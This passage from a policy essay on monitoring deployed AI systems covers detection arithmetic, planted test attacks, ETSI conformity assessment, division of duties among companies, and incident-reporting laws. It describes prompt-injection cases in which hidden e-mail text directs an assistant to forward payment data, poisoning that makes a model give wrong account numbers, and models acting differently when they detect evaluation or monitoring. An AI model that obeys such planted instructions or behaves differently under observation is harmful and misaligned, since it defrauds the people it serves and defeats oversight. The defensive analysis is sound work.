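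Detection and false positive rates depend heavily on whether they are counted per message or per conversation. Suppose a monitor has a 30% chance of flagging each message in an attack, and the attacker sends 20 messages. If the chances are independent, the monitor will flag at least one of them 99.9% of the time. Under the same assumption, a monitor that wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages will flag 18% of harmless 20-message conversations. A supplier could truthfully advertise a detection rate per conversation next to a false positive rate per message, which would make the monitor look much better to a buyer than it is. Gekker and colleagues suggest separate standards for attacks spread over several messages, with test methods that examine conversation segments of varying length.

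### Why a high detection rate is not enough

Suppose an AI service handles 10 million interactions a day, and 100 of them are attacks. Its detector catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless interactions. It will flag 95 attacks and about 100,000 harmless interactions, so roughly one in a thousand flagged interactions is an attack.

The same detector would look excellent in a laboratory. If testers gave it 100 attacks and 100 harmless messages, it would flag 95 attacks and one harmless message, so 99% of its alarms would be right. Its detection and false-alarm rates are the same as in the service, but more of its alarms are right because attacks make up half of the laboratory's messages, compared with one in 100,000 of the service's.

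The table shows what happens at lower false positive rates if the detector still catches 95 attacks a day. The last column assumes that an employee spends five minutes on each alarm and works eight hours a day.

| False positive rate | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real | Employees needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | About 100,000 | 0.1% | About 1,040 |
| 0.1% | About 10,000 | 0.9% | About 105 |
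| 0.01% | About 1,000 | 9% | About 11 |
| 0.001% | About 100 | 49% | 2 |

Few companies would employ a thousand people to read alarms, and those people would soon stop expecting to find an attack. Even at a false-positive rate of 0.01%, more than nine in ten alarms are false, but a team of 11 to read them is realistic for a service of this size.

Operators usually lower a detector's false positive rate by making it require stronger evidence, which also makes it miss more attacks. A standard should therefore require operators to measure both the false positive rate and the detection rate at the setting they use in live operation. Otherwise a supplier could measure detection at the most sensitive setting and false positives at the least sensitive one.

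These figures are also a reason not to set one false positive rate for everybody. At a rate of 1%, a small bank whose chatbot receives 2,000 messages a day would get 20 false alarms, which one employee could deal with in under two hours. If the software blocks suspicious messages automatically, the acceptable rate may depend on customers instead of staff time, because the bank may be unwilling to wrongly refuse 20 customers a day.

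### Adding a second check

The large service could pass every flagged interaction through a slower, more careful check before a person sees it. Suppose this check confirms 90% of the real attacks it receives and 1% of the false alarms. Employees would then see about 86 attacks and 1,000 false alarms a day. The check would remove 99,000 false alarms a day but also discard nine or ten attacks that the detector had caught. Over both stages, the detection rate would be 85.5% and the false positive rate would be 0.01%.

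The careful check can use much more compute per interaction than the detector because it runs on only 1% of the traffic. If it uses 100 times as much, the two together use twice the compute of the detector alone. Running the careful check on all traffic would raise that to about 100 times.

The calculation assumes that the careful check dismisses almost all of the detector's false alarms. But two models trained on similar examples may both flag the same harmless messages, such as a customer asking how to report a scam. If the check confirmed 20% of the false alarms instead of 1%, employees would still receive 20,000 of them a day. The operator can't learn this rate from the supplier's figures on how the check performs on ordinary traffic, and has to test the check on messages that the detector has flagged.

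The check also doesn't cover the five attacks that the detector missed. Sidhu and colleagues describe how AI providers use several layers to deal with both problems. Filters and quick classifiers examine inputs and outputs as they arrive, slower classifiers analyse whatever these flag, and other monitors periodically search the accumulated logs for failures that the quick ones couldn't detect. Log review can find some of the missed attacks, but only days or weeks later.

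Operators can also cut the number of alarms by merging duplicates and dealing with severe ones first. Sidhu and colleagues recommend this, provided that auditors can inspect any rule that suppresses alarms and that no such rule hides severe alarms or new kinds of anomaly. These conditions matter because the easiest way to reduce a backlog is to switch off the most frequent alarm.

### The limits of sampling

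An operator might prefer to have people read a random sample of interactions. If attacks occur with frequency p and people review n interactions, the chance of seeing at least one attack is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance, n must be about 3/p. In the example, p is one in 100,000, so the operator would have to review about 300,000 interactions, or 3% of a day's traffic. At one minute each, that is 5,000 hours of work. A team that read 1,000 interactions a day would need 300 days.

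This also assumes that reviewers recognise an attack when they see one. A sample of 3% would contain only about three of the day's 100 attacks, so sampling can reveal that attacks are happening but can't stop most of them.

Operators can improve their chance of finding attacks by sampling the interactions where attacks are more likely. Suppose one interaction in ten involves an assistant that reads outside text and then uses a tool, and these interactions contain 90 of the 100 attacks. A reviewer who samples only this group needs about 33,000 interactions, instead of 300,000, for the same chance of finding one. This sample excludes the other ten attacks, so the operator should also review a smaller random sample of everything else, at least to check whether its assumption about where attacks occur still holds.

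Sampling is least useful for finding out what a detector misses. The detector in the example misses five attacks a day among nearly 10 million unflagged interactions. Reviewers would have to read about 4.5 million of those interactions to have a 95% chance of finding even one missed attack. (The 3/p shortcut doesn't apply here because the sample is such a large part of the total.) Sidhu and colleagues recommend that organisations set limits for both false positives and false negatives (missed attacks) and record how many of each occur. The operator can count false positives because employees look at every alarm, but it can't count missed attacks directly and needs another way to estimate them.

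### Baselines and alarm thresholds

Some attacks are visible only as a change in numbers. To detect them, an operator needs a baseline (the level it expects in normal use) and a threshold at which somebody has to investigate.

Suppose a chatbot handles 10,000 messages an hour, and its filter normally flags 20 of them. That count will vary by chance even when nothing is wrong. For rare, independent events, the standard deviation, the usual measure of this variation, is about the square root of the expected number, or 4.5 here. A common rule is to raise an alarm at three standard deviations above the baseline, which is 33.4, so 34 flagged messages would trigger it. Chance alone would produce 34 or more about once every 370 hours, or roughly every two weeks, which an operator can tolerate.

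How quickly the alarm detects an attack depends on the attack's size:

- An attack that adds 20 flagged messages an hour has about an 85% chance of setting off the alarm in the first hour.
- One that adds ten has a chance of about one in four each hour, so detection takes four hours on average.
- One that adds three takes more than two days on average.

The operator could catch the slow attack sooner by also counting over a whole day. It would normally expect 480 flagged messages a day, and the same rule would set the alarm at 546. An attack that adds three an hour raises the expected total to 552, so the operator would have about a 60% chance of detecting it on the first day. An operator should still count over short periods as well, because they are better for detecting sudden attacks.

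Real traffic is less regular than the calculation assumes. Many customers ask about the same thing after a news story, and far fewer people write at four in the morning. An operator that applied the threshold of 34 at every hour would get more false alarms than predicted during busy times and miss attacks during quiet times. The operator needs separate baselines for different hours and days.

Baselines also go out of date. Sidhu and colleagues recommend recalculating thresholds regularly, such as monthly or quarterly, and after events such as a model update, a change to a safety filter or a large shift in the data. Operators should log these decisions and validate them. But a patient attacker could exploit frequent recalculation. If flagged messages rise by 5% a week and the operator resets the baseline every week, no single week looks unusual, yet after 12 weeks the baseline has risen from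 20 to about 36, which is above the original alarm threshold. Comparing new data with an old baseline would reveal the increase. An operator should also find out why the data shifted before accepting the new level as normal.

Drift and data poisoning can produce the same change in the numbers, so the cause of a change can be hard to find. Even detecting drift is one of the monitoring challenges that Rao and colleagues list.

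A bank whose fraud model has begun to miss more fraudulent payments can narrow down the cause if it has kept the previous model and a set of old payments. If the previous model also does badly on this month's payments, the payments have probably changed, which suggests drift. If the new model does worse on the old payments than the previous model did, something went wrong in retraining, and the bank should examine the data used for it. A worse result doesn't prove poisoning, since careless labelling has the same effect. Testing on old payments also fails if the attacker has taught the model to ignore payments with one particular reference, because no old payment will contain that reference.

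### How well do monitors perform in practice?

Evidence from live services is much more limited than the arithmetic. Sidhu and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis by Yan and colleagues of incidents in generative AI cloud services, which found that people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. Automated monitoring therefore failed to report more than a third of the known incidents, or was slower than people to do so.

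The 62% figure is not the monitors' detection rate, because the analysis could not include incidents that nobody noticed. It also covered production incidents in general, not just attacks, and ordinary faults are probably easier to detect because nobody is trying to hide them. The figure comes without a false positive rate, so it doesn't show how many alarms the staff had to read.

The share was much lower in Mumtaz and colleagues' study, where organisations had detected only 5% of the incidents themselves. That study relied on press reports, whereas engineers also record production incidents that journalists never hear about. The gap between 5% and 62% is largely due to this difference in sources, and neither number would help a bank choose a monitor.

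Companies describe the kinds of monitoring they use but do not always report results. In a survey of company policies, Sidhu and colleagues report that Microsoft uses classifiers to block harmful content and can detect jailbreaks and indirect prompt injection. xAI monitors its systems in real time and raises alerts when readings pass a threshold. OpenAI's framework includes usage monitoring but gives no operational details. The survey's summaries of these three companies contain no detection rates, false positive rates or costs. OpenAI also tested a safeguard on records of the Hugging Face intrusion, but the test produced no false positive rate because it used only runs the company already knew were bad.

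A buyer could compare two monitors only if each supplier stated which attacks it tested, how many, and whether the attackers could see the monitor's responses and adapt. Adapting can make a large difference, because an attacker who gets 50 tries and learns from each refusal will find gaps that a fixed list of old attacks will not. The supplier would also have to report the false positive rate on real traffic, how much computing and staff time the monitor needs, and how much delay it adds. Some models have detected that they were being evaluated, and a model may similarly behave differently when it is being monitored, so a good result in an announced test may not carry over to ordinary use.

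### Planted test attacks

Operators can't count the attacks they miss, so the most direct way to measure a detection rate is to stage a known number of attacks. A tester outside the monitoring team launches them in the live system at random times, records when each one began, and later compares that record with the alerts. The comparison shows the detection rate, how long detection takes, and which types of attack the monitoring detects.

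To test an office assistant for a flaw like EchoLeak, the tester could e-mail a dummy employee a message with hidden instructions for the assistant to put an invented account number into a web address that the tester controls. A working monitor would raise an alert, and if the monitor fails, only the invented number leaks. One senior manager should know about the test, so that nobody shuts down the service or calls the police.

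The number of test attacks needed depends on the detection rate the operator wants to claim. If a monitor's true detection rate were 95%, its chance of catching 59 independent attacks in a row would be 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. If the monitor catches all 59, the operator can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the monitor detects at least 95% of attacks of that kind.

| Claimed detection rate | Planted attacks needed, with none missed |
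|---|---|
| 80% | 14 |
| 90% | 29 |
| 95% | 59 |
| 99% | 299 |

Testing five types of attack to the 95% level would take 59 planted attacks of each type, or 295 in total, which is very few in a service with millions of interactions. But a monitor fails if it misses any of the 59, so even one with a true detection rate of 99% would pass only 55% of the time. A standard could instead allow one miss in 93 attacks or two in 124. Either would give the same confidence, and good monitors would fail less often.

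The attacks must also differ from each other, because fifty-nine copies of one e-mail with the names changed amount to little more than one test. Planted attacks can show that a monitor still catches the kinds of attack the tester thought of, but the detection rate for an entirely new technique could be anywhere from zero to 100%.

The other measures are easier to check. An assessor can estimate the false positive rate by having an independent reviewer examine a random sample of one day's alarms. To check coverage of activity, the assessor can compare the number of requests in the server's own records with the number the monitor examined. If the server handled 10 million and the monitor examined 9.4 million, the operator has to explain the missing 6%. A standard could include both checks now, before anyone agrees on a minimum detection rate.

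### Who does the checking?

ETSI refers readers to a companion document, TS 104 216, for guidance on evaluating AI systems against the provisions of EN 304 223. In January 2026, Wired-Gov, a British public-sector news service, described TS 104 216 as still in development. It was not among the four documents featured in July on ETSI's committee page, *TC SAI*, but that page shows only a selection.

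TS 104 216 can help assessors apply the provisions consistently, but it can't fill gaps in them. Under Principle 12, an assessor can fail an operator for keeping no logs, but not for using a monitor that misses half of all attacks. ETSI also recommends, but does not require, that developers and operators use independent security testers with relevant skills.

A different ETSI committee has addressed the problem that AI systems change after they are assessed. Its Technical Specification, *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (January 2026), replaces occasional reviews with recurring measurements and automated collection of evidence from the live system, according to Help Net Security's *Audits for AI systems that keep changing*. ETSI says the specification shows organisations how to turn high-level requirements into criteria they can assess. Fraunhofer FOKUS,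 a German research institute that promotes the method, argues on its web page *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment* that certificates based on a single date are inadequate for systems that change quickly.

That argument is convincing for monitoring. A certificate issued in March is little evidence of how well a detector works after the operator changes its threshold in April. But there is less evidence on how well continuous auditing works. Knoblauch and Shrestha (2025) tried it in a proof of concept on one system, which answers questions about medical images, and applied only part of the guidelines they had chosen. One trial can show that the method is feasible, but not that a bank could run it at a reasonable cost or that it would detect a failing security monitor.

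In automated evidence, a week without alarms could mean either that there were no attacks or that the detector had stopped working. Continuous auditing would need planted attacks to tell these apart, for example a few every day at random times and a larger round when the operator changes the model or the detector.

Someone independent should choose at least some of those attacks, because a monitoring team that writes its own test will tend to include what it already knows how to catch. The experts in Gekker and colleagues' study ranked protocols for auditing AI companies and systems seventh in importance, and specifications for expert attack testing second in cost-effectiveness. Some of the study's authors work for Irregular and have a commercial interest in both, but the case for outside testing doesn't depend on their word, since an operator has an obvious interest in passing its own test.

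Outside assessors will need different skills from people who check documents, because they have to devise realistic attacks, plant them without causing damage and interpret small samples. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) examines how the choice of assessment procedure under the EU's law affects the requirements that assessment bodies must meet.

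There isn't even a settled definition of what is being assessed. A bank's chatbot may consist of a rented model, the bank's instructions and a filter from a third company, and each can change independently. The bank and its assessor have to agree on which of these the certificate covers and which changes invalidate it. A list of new projects from ISO/IEC/ITU (2026) includes a framework for describing AI systems as objects of conformity assessment, but the framework was only a proposal in April.

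### Keeping the requirements up to date

Detection targets will go out of date faster than most other parts of a standard. A list of attack types written in 2023 would have included little about agents, and an ambitious detection rate may become easy to reach within a year. Gekker and colleagues recommend regular reviews involving developers, researchers and operational teams.

One way to do this is to divide the text into a stable core and a technical annex. The core would require operators to set a target for each type of attack, measure the results by a prescribed method, and keep the evidence. The annex would list the attack types, sample sizes and any minimum rates, and the committee would revise it more often, perhaps every six months.

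ETSI could already do this by publishing the annex as a Technical Specification, which needs only the committee's approval. Under ETSI's rules, a reference without a version number always points to the latest version of a document. A core standard could therefore make the annex compulsory through such a reference, and each revision would then apply automatically. EN 304 223, however, has no compulsory references, and it lists TS 104 216 as a document that may be useful but is not needed for conformity.

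Automatic updates would commit a supplier that signs a three-year contract to requirements that nobody has written yet. A transition period of perhaps six months after each revision would help, although attackers could exploit the delay. Automatic updates would also fit badly with EU harmonised standards, because the European Commission reviews a text before citing it and could hardly approve future versions in advance. Each new annex to those standards would probably need its own review.

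### Would operators game the targets?

Operators will probably look for the easiest way to meet a detection target, a worry that attendees at NIST's workshops raised about measures in general. An operator could train its detector on last year's planted attacks, classify a missed attack as a system fault, start timing detection only when an employee opens the file, or leave its most troublesome customers out of the count.

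Several of these tricks become harder if a standard uses the measures together. An operator that raises its alarm threshold to reduce false positives will miss more planted attacks, and one that flags everything will have a very high false positive rate. Leaving customers out lowers the coverage figure if the assessor takes the total from the server's records. If the tester records when each attack starts, the operator can't choose when timing begins.

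The most serious problem is that operators can train their detectors on the test. Even if assessors keep their attacks secret and replace them regularly, a large operator will record every planted attack it notices and can learn from them. This is useful up to a point, since a detector trained on 300 varied attacks is better than one that wasn't. It becomes harmful when the operator moves money from investigating strange new behaviour to improving its score on familiar attacks. A standard could reduce the incentive to do this by requiring assessors to include some techniques that have never appeared in a test and to report those results separately, without a pass mark.

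Who sets the targets also affects how operators can game them. Most operators will stop at a universal minimum, and if each sets its own target, some will choose one they already meet. A monitoring standard could follow the example of PCI DSS by first fixing the formulas, the test method and the sample sizes, and letting operators choose and justify their rates. After a year or two of comparable results, the committee would know which minimum rates are realistic and could add them to the annex.

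Operators can also perform badly without targets, and then nobody finds out. A bank that has never tested its monitor doesn't know whether the monitor catches 95% of prompt injections or 5%, and neither do its customers. Even a test that the bank has partly learned to pass would distinguish between the two.

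## Who has to monitor, who has to act, and who has to be told?

A bank can test monitoring only on the parts of its AI system that it can see. A deployed system usually runs across several companies' computers, and each company sees different traces of an attack. Srikumar and colleagues, quoted by Rao and colleagues, write that developers, hosts and providers "have only partial information" for monitoring after deployment.

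### What each company can see

Suppose a bank gives its staff an assistant that reads their e-mail and can send messages. A software company, the application builder, made the assistant. The assistant sends each request to a language model through the model developer's interface, and the developer runs the model on machines it rents from a cloud host. The table shows what each company would typically see, though contracts and encryption can change any entry.

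| Company | Prompts | Tool calls | Model internals | Network traffic | Effects on others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Full text during processing, and later if it may store it | What the model asks for, but not always what happens next | Yes | Traffic to its own interface | Complaints from outsiders |
| Cloud host | Normally not the content | Normally not the content | Normally not, although the model runs on its machines | Volumes and addresses | Complaints about an address it owns |
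| Application builder | Full text, including retrieved e-mails | The call and its result | No | Traffic to and from its own servers | Problems that several customers report |
| Operator (the bank) | What staff type, and the rest if the builder shares it | The results in its own systems, such as a sent message | No | Its own network | Harm to its customers and business partners |

The builder has the fullest record of what the assistant did. But only the bank knows what its staff normally do, and only the developer can compare requests from customers of many builders.

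### A no-retention contract

Now suppose the contract bars the developer from storing prompts or answers, which the bank may want in order to protect confidential messages. The developer may run filters on a message while the model processes it, but must then delete the text. The builder still keeps a log for the bank. Three attacks would be hard for any one company to detect alone.

A criminal posing as one of the bank's suppliers sends an employee an e-mail with hidden text that tells the assistant to forward next month's payment list to a new address. The builder's log contains both the e-mail and the tool call, but the builder doesn't know the bank's suppliers, so it can't tell whether this one really changed its address. The bank's payments team knows that the supplier hasn't changed its address, but sees only an ordinary message leaving an employee's account. The developer's filter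 passes the hidden text because it reads like normal business.

The criminal then sends similar e-mails to 40 companies that use assistants from different builders. Each company and builder sees what looks like a single odd request. Only the developer, which handles all 40, could notice the repetition, but it has deleted the first four by the time the fifth arrives.

In the last case, someone has poisoned the developer's training data so that the model gives the wrong account number whenever a message contains a certain phrase. The bank discovers weeks later that a payment went to the wrong account, and may blame a typing error. The developer could examine the model and its training data, but it doesn't know that the answer was wrong and no longer has the conversation.

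The bank can improve matters without giving up its no-retention contract. It can keep its own copy of the text, release a single conversation to the developer when an alert justifies it, and require the developer to pass on filter warnings immediately. These measures would help with the false supplier and the poisoned model, but less with the 40 e-mails, because each company would have to suspect something before it released anything. The contract could also let the developer keep some information without the text, such as the number of warnings for each customer, but an attack that triggers no warnings wouldn't show up in those numbers.

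### Open-weight models

Once the developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, anyone can download and run it, and the developer sees no prompts, tool calls or traffic unless users share them. According to Rao and colleagues, one attendee at NIST's workshops described such models as "harder to monitor and impossible to retract". A developer that discovers poisoning can publish a corrected version, but can't make anyone delete the old one.

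An operator that runs the model on its own servers can see more. The bank could inspect the model's internals as well as its prompts and network traffic, and could keep any of them without the developer's permission. It would need staff who could interpret what they found, and it would probably still lack the training data. Nobody could compare the e-mails sent to the 40 companies, because no single company would handle them all.

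Misuse is harder to monitor. A criminal who runs an open-weight model on his own computer acts as host, builder and operator, so the first sign of misuse may appear on a victim's network. An attendee told NIST that people can fine-tune models to generate child sexual abuse material and that many organisations do not monitor for this.

ETSI acknowledges that some of its provisions for developers are less applicable to systems involving open-source models. But developers of these models can still publish a vulnerability disclosure policy and release cryptographic hashes, as ETSI requires. Operators can use the hashes to check that nobody has altered their copy, although a matching hash doesn't rule out poisoning before release. A standard could also ask these developers to maintain a public list of security notices, and ask operators to subscribe to it. Requiring developers to monitor every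 downstream use would be unrealistic.

### Dividing the duty

ETSI assigns duties by role. Operators handle logging and analysis, and they share responsibility with developers for monitoring internal states and performance. Each company therefore knows its duties before it signs a contract, an assessor has a list to check, and a supplier can't escape a duty by leaving it out of its terms.

ETSI assigns duties by role, but the organization in a role may not be able to see the attack it is meant to monitor for. For example, ETSI recommends that operators monitor for data poisoning, but a bank that rents a model can't see its training data. Where ETSI names both operators and developers, each may assume the other is doing the work. ETSI also has no separate role for cloud hosts. It only recommends that developers and operators make sure their contracts with cloud providers support its infrastructure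 requirements.

Dividing duties by role can also be hard on small operators. Under ETSI's definition, a dental practice with six staff and a rented AI booking assistant is an operator, just as a national bank is. ETSI eases the burden by letting operators consider cost when they choose controls. Its definition also includes businesses that deploy AI for others under contract, so the practice's supplier may share the duties, but the practice would still have to work out which ones the supplier had taken on.

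A second approach gives each duty to whoever can see the signal. This is probably the most efficient approach, since one filter at the developer can protect thousands of dental practices that could never build their own. It also avoids requiring a company to detect what it can't see.

But a company partly chooses what it can see. A developer could avoid the duty by offering only no-retention contracts, and a builder could avoid it by switching off its logs. A standard that closed this loophole by requiring companies to see more would push them to collect more private text. The developer would also have to do most of the work despite knowing little about each customer's business, and its filter would still fail in the false supplier case.

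The companies could instead settle the matter by contract. They know their own system better than a committee does, can change the terms when they add a tool, and can sue if someone breaches them. ETSI already relies on contracts in places. For example, it recommends that companies agree with end-users on what help the companies will provide after a cyber security incident.

A large bank can negotiate such terms, but a dental practice usually has to accept the supplier's standard ones. Even the bank may have no contract with the cloud host, which deals only with the developer. An outside organisation that the assistant attacks has no contract with any of them.

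A standard could combine these approaches by requiring each operator to keep a list of signals, based on the columns of the visibility table, and to name a company responsible for each. By default, responsibility would follow each company's role, but a signal that only one company can see would go to that company. Contracts would record who is responsible for what. An assessor could check that every signal has an owner and that each named company has agreed. The supplier would complete the list for the dental practice, which would mainly need a way to switch the assistant off and a contact at the supplier who answers the phone.

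### After an alert

Someone then has to respond to what the monitoring finds. Rao and colleagues report that one attendee complained it was unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected", and another asked who could act on a finding. ETSI requires developers and operators to create and test an incident management plan, but it doesn't specify severity levels, time limits, or who should have the power to stop a system.

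The table shows what a plan for the bank's assistant might contain. The levels and times are examples, and a hospital or a dental practice would choose different ones.

| Level | Example | First action | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A filter blocks a suspicious e-mail | An analyst reviews it | Next working day |
| 2 | The assistant follows a hidden instruction, but its permissions stop it | Remove its ability to send messages | 4 hours |
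| 3 | Customer data leaves the bank | Suspend the assistant and cancel its credentials | 30 minutes |
| 4 | The assistant breaks into another organisation's system | Shut it down automatically, then warn the victim | Shutdown immediately, warning within 24 hours |

The plan should name a person, and a deputy for nights and holidays, who can restrict or stop the assistant without asking anyone else. An alert alone is not enough, since OpenAI's staff investigated one two weeks before the Hugging Face intrusion and let the test continue. Gekker and colleagues also want organisations to define who may take disruptive steps, and suggest exercises to check whether everyone knows. Most alarms will be false, so the named person should begin with steps that are easy to reverse, such as removing one tool, unless harm is already under way. The bank also shouldn't punish a reasonable stop that proves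 unnecessary, because that would make people wait too long to stop the assistant next time.

The EU's voluntary code for general-purpose models covers part of this. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), providers must allocate responsibility for risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. They must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, computing power and access to information. These requirements apply inside the company that provides the model and do not specify who at the bank can switch off the assistant.

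Some responses are available to only one of the companies involved. Gekker and colleagues suggest that organisations deploying AI should disable affected applications and contain compromised connections, while the provider should cancel access to its interface, freeze fine-tuning, restrict an agent's abilities or return to a model version known to be safe. The bank can't repair a rented model itself, so it needs an emergency contact at the developer and an agreed response time.

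ETSI recommends, but doesn't require, that operators be able to restore a known good state. For the bank's assistant, this means restoring an earlier model along with the system prompt, permissions, stored memories and the documents the assistant can read. If the bank restores all the software but leaves the criminal's e-mail in the inbox, the attack may happen again. In a poisoning case, the latest backup may also be poisoned, so the operator needs older versions and a way to test them.

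Restoring the system can also destroy evidence. The bank should first copy the relevant logs, the model version number, the settings and the assistant's memory, and suspend automatic deletion. If an attack is still causing harm, the bank can cut the assistant's connections immediately and make the copies before repairing anything. Under the AI Act, a provider investigating a serious incident must inform the authorities before altering a high-risk system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. This rule concerns investigations, so it probably doesn't prevent an emergency shutdown.

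### What the reporting laws require

The European Commission's *Article 73* sets out the reporting duty for high-risk systems. The general-purpose code and two US state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, cover developers of the most capable models. The table gives the state laws' main terms as enacted in 2025.

| Rule | Who reports | Main triggers | Deadline for the first report |
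|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement |
| EU general-purpose code | Signatories with models that pose systemic risk | Similar harms, plus serious cyber security breaches | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 for a cyber security breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm |
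| SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Catastrophic harm; death or injury from stolen weights or loss of control; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury |
| RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | Serious safety incidents involving those models | 72 hours |

act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists the same 2-, 5-, 10- and 15-day deadlines as the code, followed by updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Article 73 also allows an incomplete first report, so a company has little reason to stay silent until it has finished its investigation.

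The code's deadline for cyber security breaches is the most relevant here. Theft of confidential data through a flaw like EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot might not injure anyone or disrupt critical infrastructure, in which case California's triggers probably wouldn't apply. Article 73 might apply if the theft broke laws protecting fundamental rights and the system was high-risk, but an office assistant usually isn't. The bank that runs the assistant wouldn't have to report the theft under any of the four rules, though EU data protection law could require it to report a breach of personal data within 72 hours.

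All four deadlines depend on when the company learns of the incident. A company that never reads its logs may therefore avoid reporting an incident that it might have had to report within the week if it read them every day. Reporting rules can thus discourage monitoring. A standard that required companies to analyze their logs within a fixed time would reduce this incentive.

None of the four requires a company to notify the organisation that the company's AI system attacked. They require reports to public authorities, which might not pass on a warning. OpenAI took at least 29 days to e-mail Services Australia after recording the Medicare breach, and a report to a regulator in Europe or California would not by itself have alerted the portal's owner to check its logs. A monitoring standard could set a short deadline for companies to notify victims directly and allow the notice to be incomplete.

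### When the duties apply

Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, so the postponement of the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028 probably delays its reporting duty too. SB 53 has applied since the start of 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The European Commission's guidance on Article 73 was due in August 2025. The Commission published a draft that September with a reporting template, and sought to align it with a common framework from the OECD. No final version appears to have followed by late 2026. The draft (European Commission, 2025) repeats the Act's definition of a serious incident as one that "directly or indirectly" leads to the listed harms. This could include harm from a decision that someone made on the system's advice.

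According to the law firm Freshfields, the draft passes the provider's reporting obligations to the deployer if the deployer can't reach the provider, for instance because the provider doesn't answer within 24 hours. This prevents an unresponsive provider from blocking a report, but a small company using a high-risk recruitment tool could have to investigate a model it can't inspect. The authorities could limit this burden by accepting a first report that contains only what the company saw.

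Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The European Commission's draft guidance explicitly excludes this duty. Commentators disagree about how the duty applies to OpenAI. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, argues that the Hugging Face intrusion was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the Act required OpenAI's report. The doubt is understandable, because a research prototype did most of the damage and an intrusion doesn't clearly amount to serious harm to property. Making unauthorised access to another organisation's computers a reporting trigger would avoid this argument.

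### Three destinations for one problem

A person who finds a problem with an AI system may have to choose between several channels, a choice that confused attendees at NIST's workshops. The channels differ because the problems have traditionally called for different responses:

- A software vulnerability goes to the company that can fix the code, usually in confidence, so that attackers don't learn about it before the fix.
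- Model misbehaviour often goes to the developer's feedback or safety team. It may appear in three attempts out of 50, and the developer may be able to make it rarer but not remove it.
- A security incident goes to the people who can limit the damage, including authorities and victims, and may have a legal deadline.

EchoLeak shows how these can overlap. It was a vulnerability that Microsoft could fix, but it also depended on a model following a stranger's instructions. If a criminal had used it to steal data, that would have been an incident too. If only one team received a report, it could repair the link filter but leave other products that use the same model open to similar instructions.

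A common form for reporting flaws would help. It could record the model version, settings, exact input, how often the attack worked and which other products the finder had tried. The company that received it could then send it to the right team, so the finder wouldn't have to classify the problem. Rao and colleagues cite Cattell and colleagues, who trace part of the difficulty to inconsistent model cards, the documents in which developers describe a model. If a developer hasn't stated what its model should do, the finder can't easily show that the model has done something wrong.

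A form isn't enough when a flaw affects several companies. Longpre and colleagues, whom Rao and colleagues also quote, point to "a lack of a centralized reporting entity". Gekker and colleagues suggest a sharing centre for AI security, like the ones banks and energy companies already use to exchange warnings. It would collect reports of incidents and near misses, remove sensitive details and send warnings while an attack was still under way. The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked information and incident sharing second in importance and sixth in cost-effectiveness.

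In the case of the 40 e-mails, one company that recognised the attack could send its text to the centre, and the other 39 could search their logs for something similar. This would allow some of the comparison that the no-retention contract prevents, without giving the developer everyone's conversations. The centre could not help if none of the 40 companies noticed anything, so they would still need their own monitoring.

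Gekker and colleagues acknowledge that competitors that exchange information may worry about antitrust law, and that a company that admits to a near miss may fear a lawsuit. They propose legal protection for reports made in good faith, along with strict limits on who can see the information and how they may use it. That protection should not cover hiding an attack from its victim. The centre would also hold descriptions of unfixed weaknesses, which would attract attackers.

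They suggest that members could fund the centre through fees and share information in return for access. A large developer could afford this, but a dental practice would gain little from joining and has nobody to read the warnings. Its supplier could join instead, if the contract or the standard required the supplier to search its customers' logs after each warning and tell the practice what it found.
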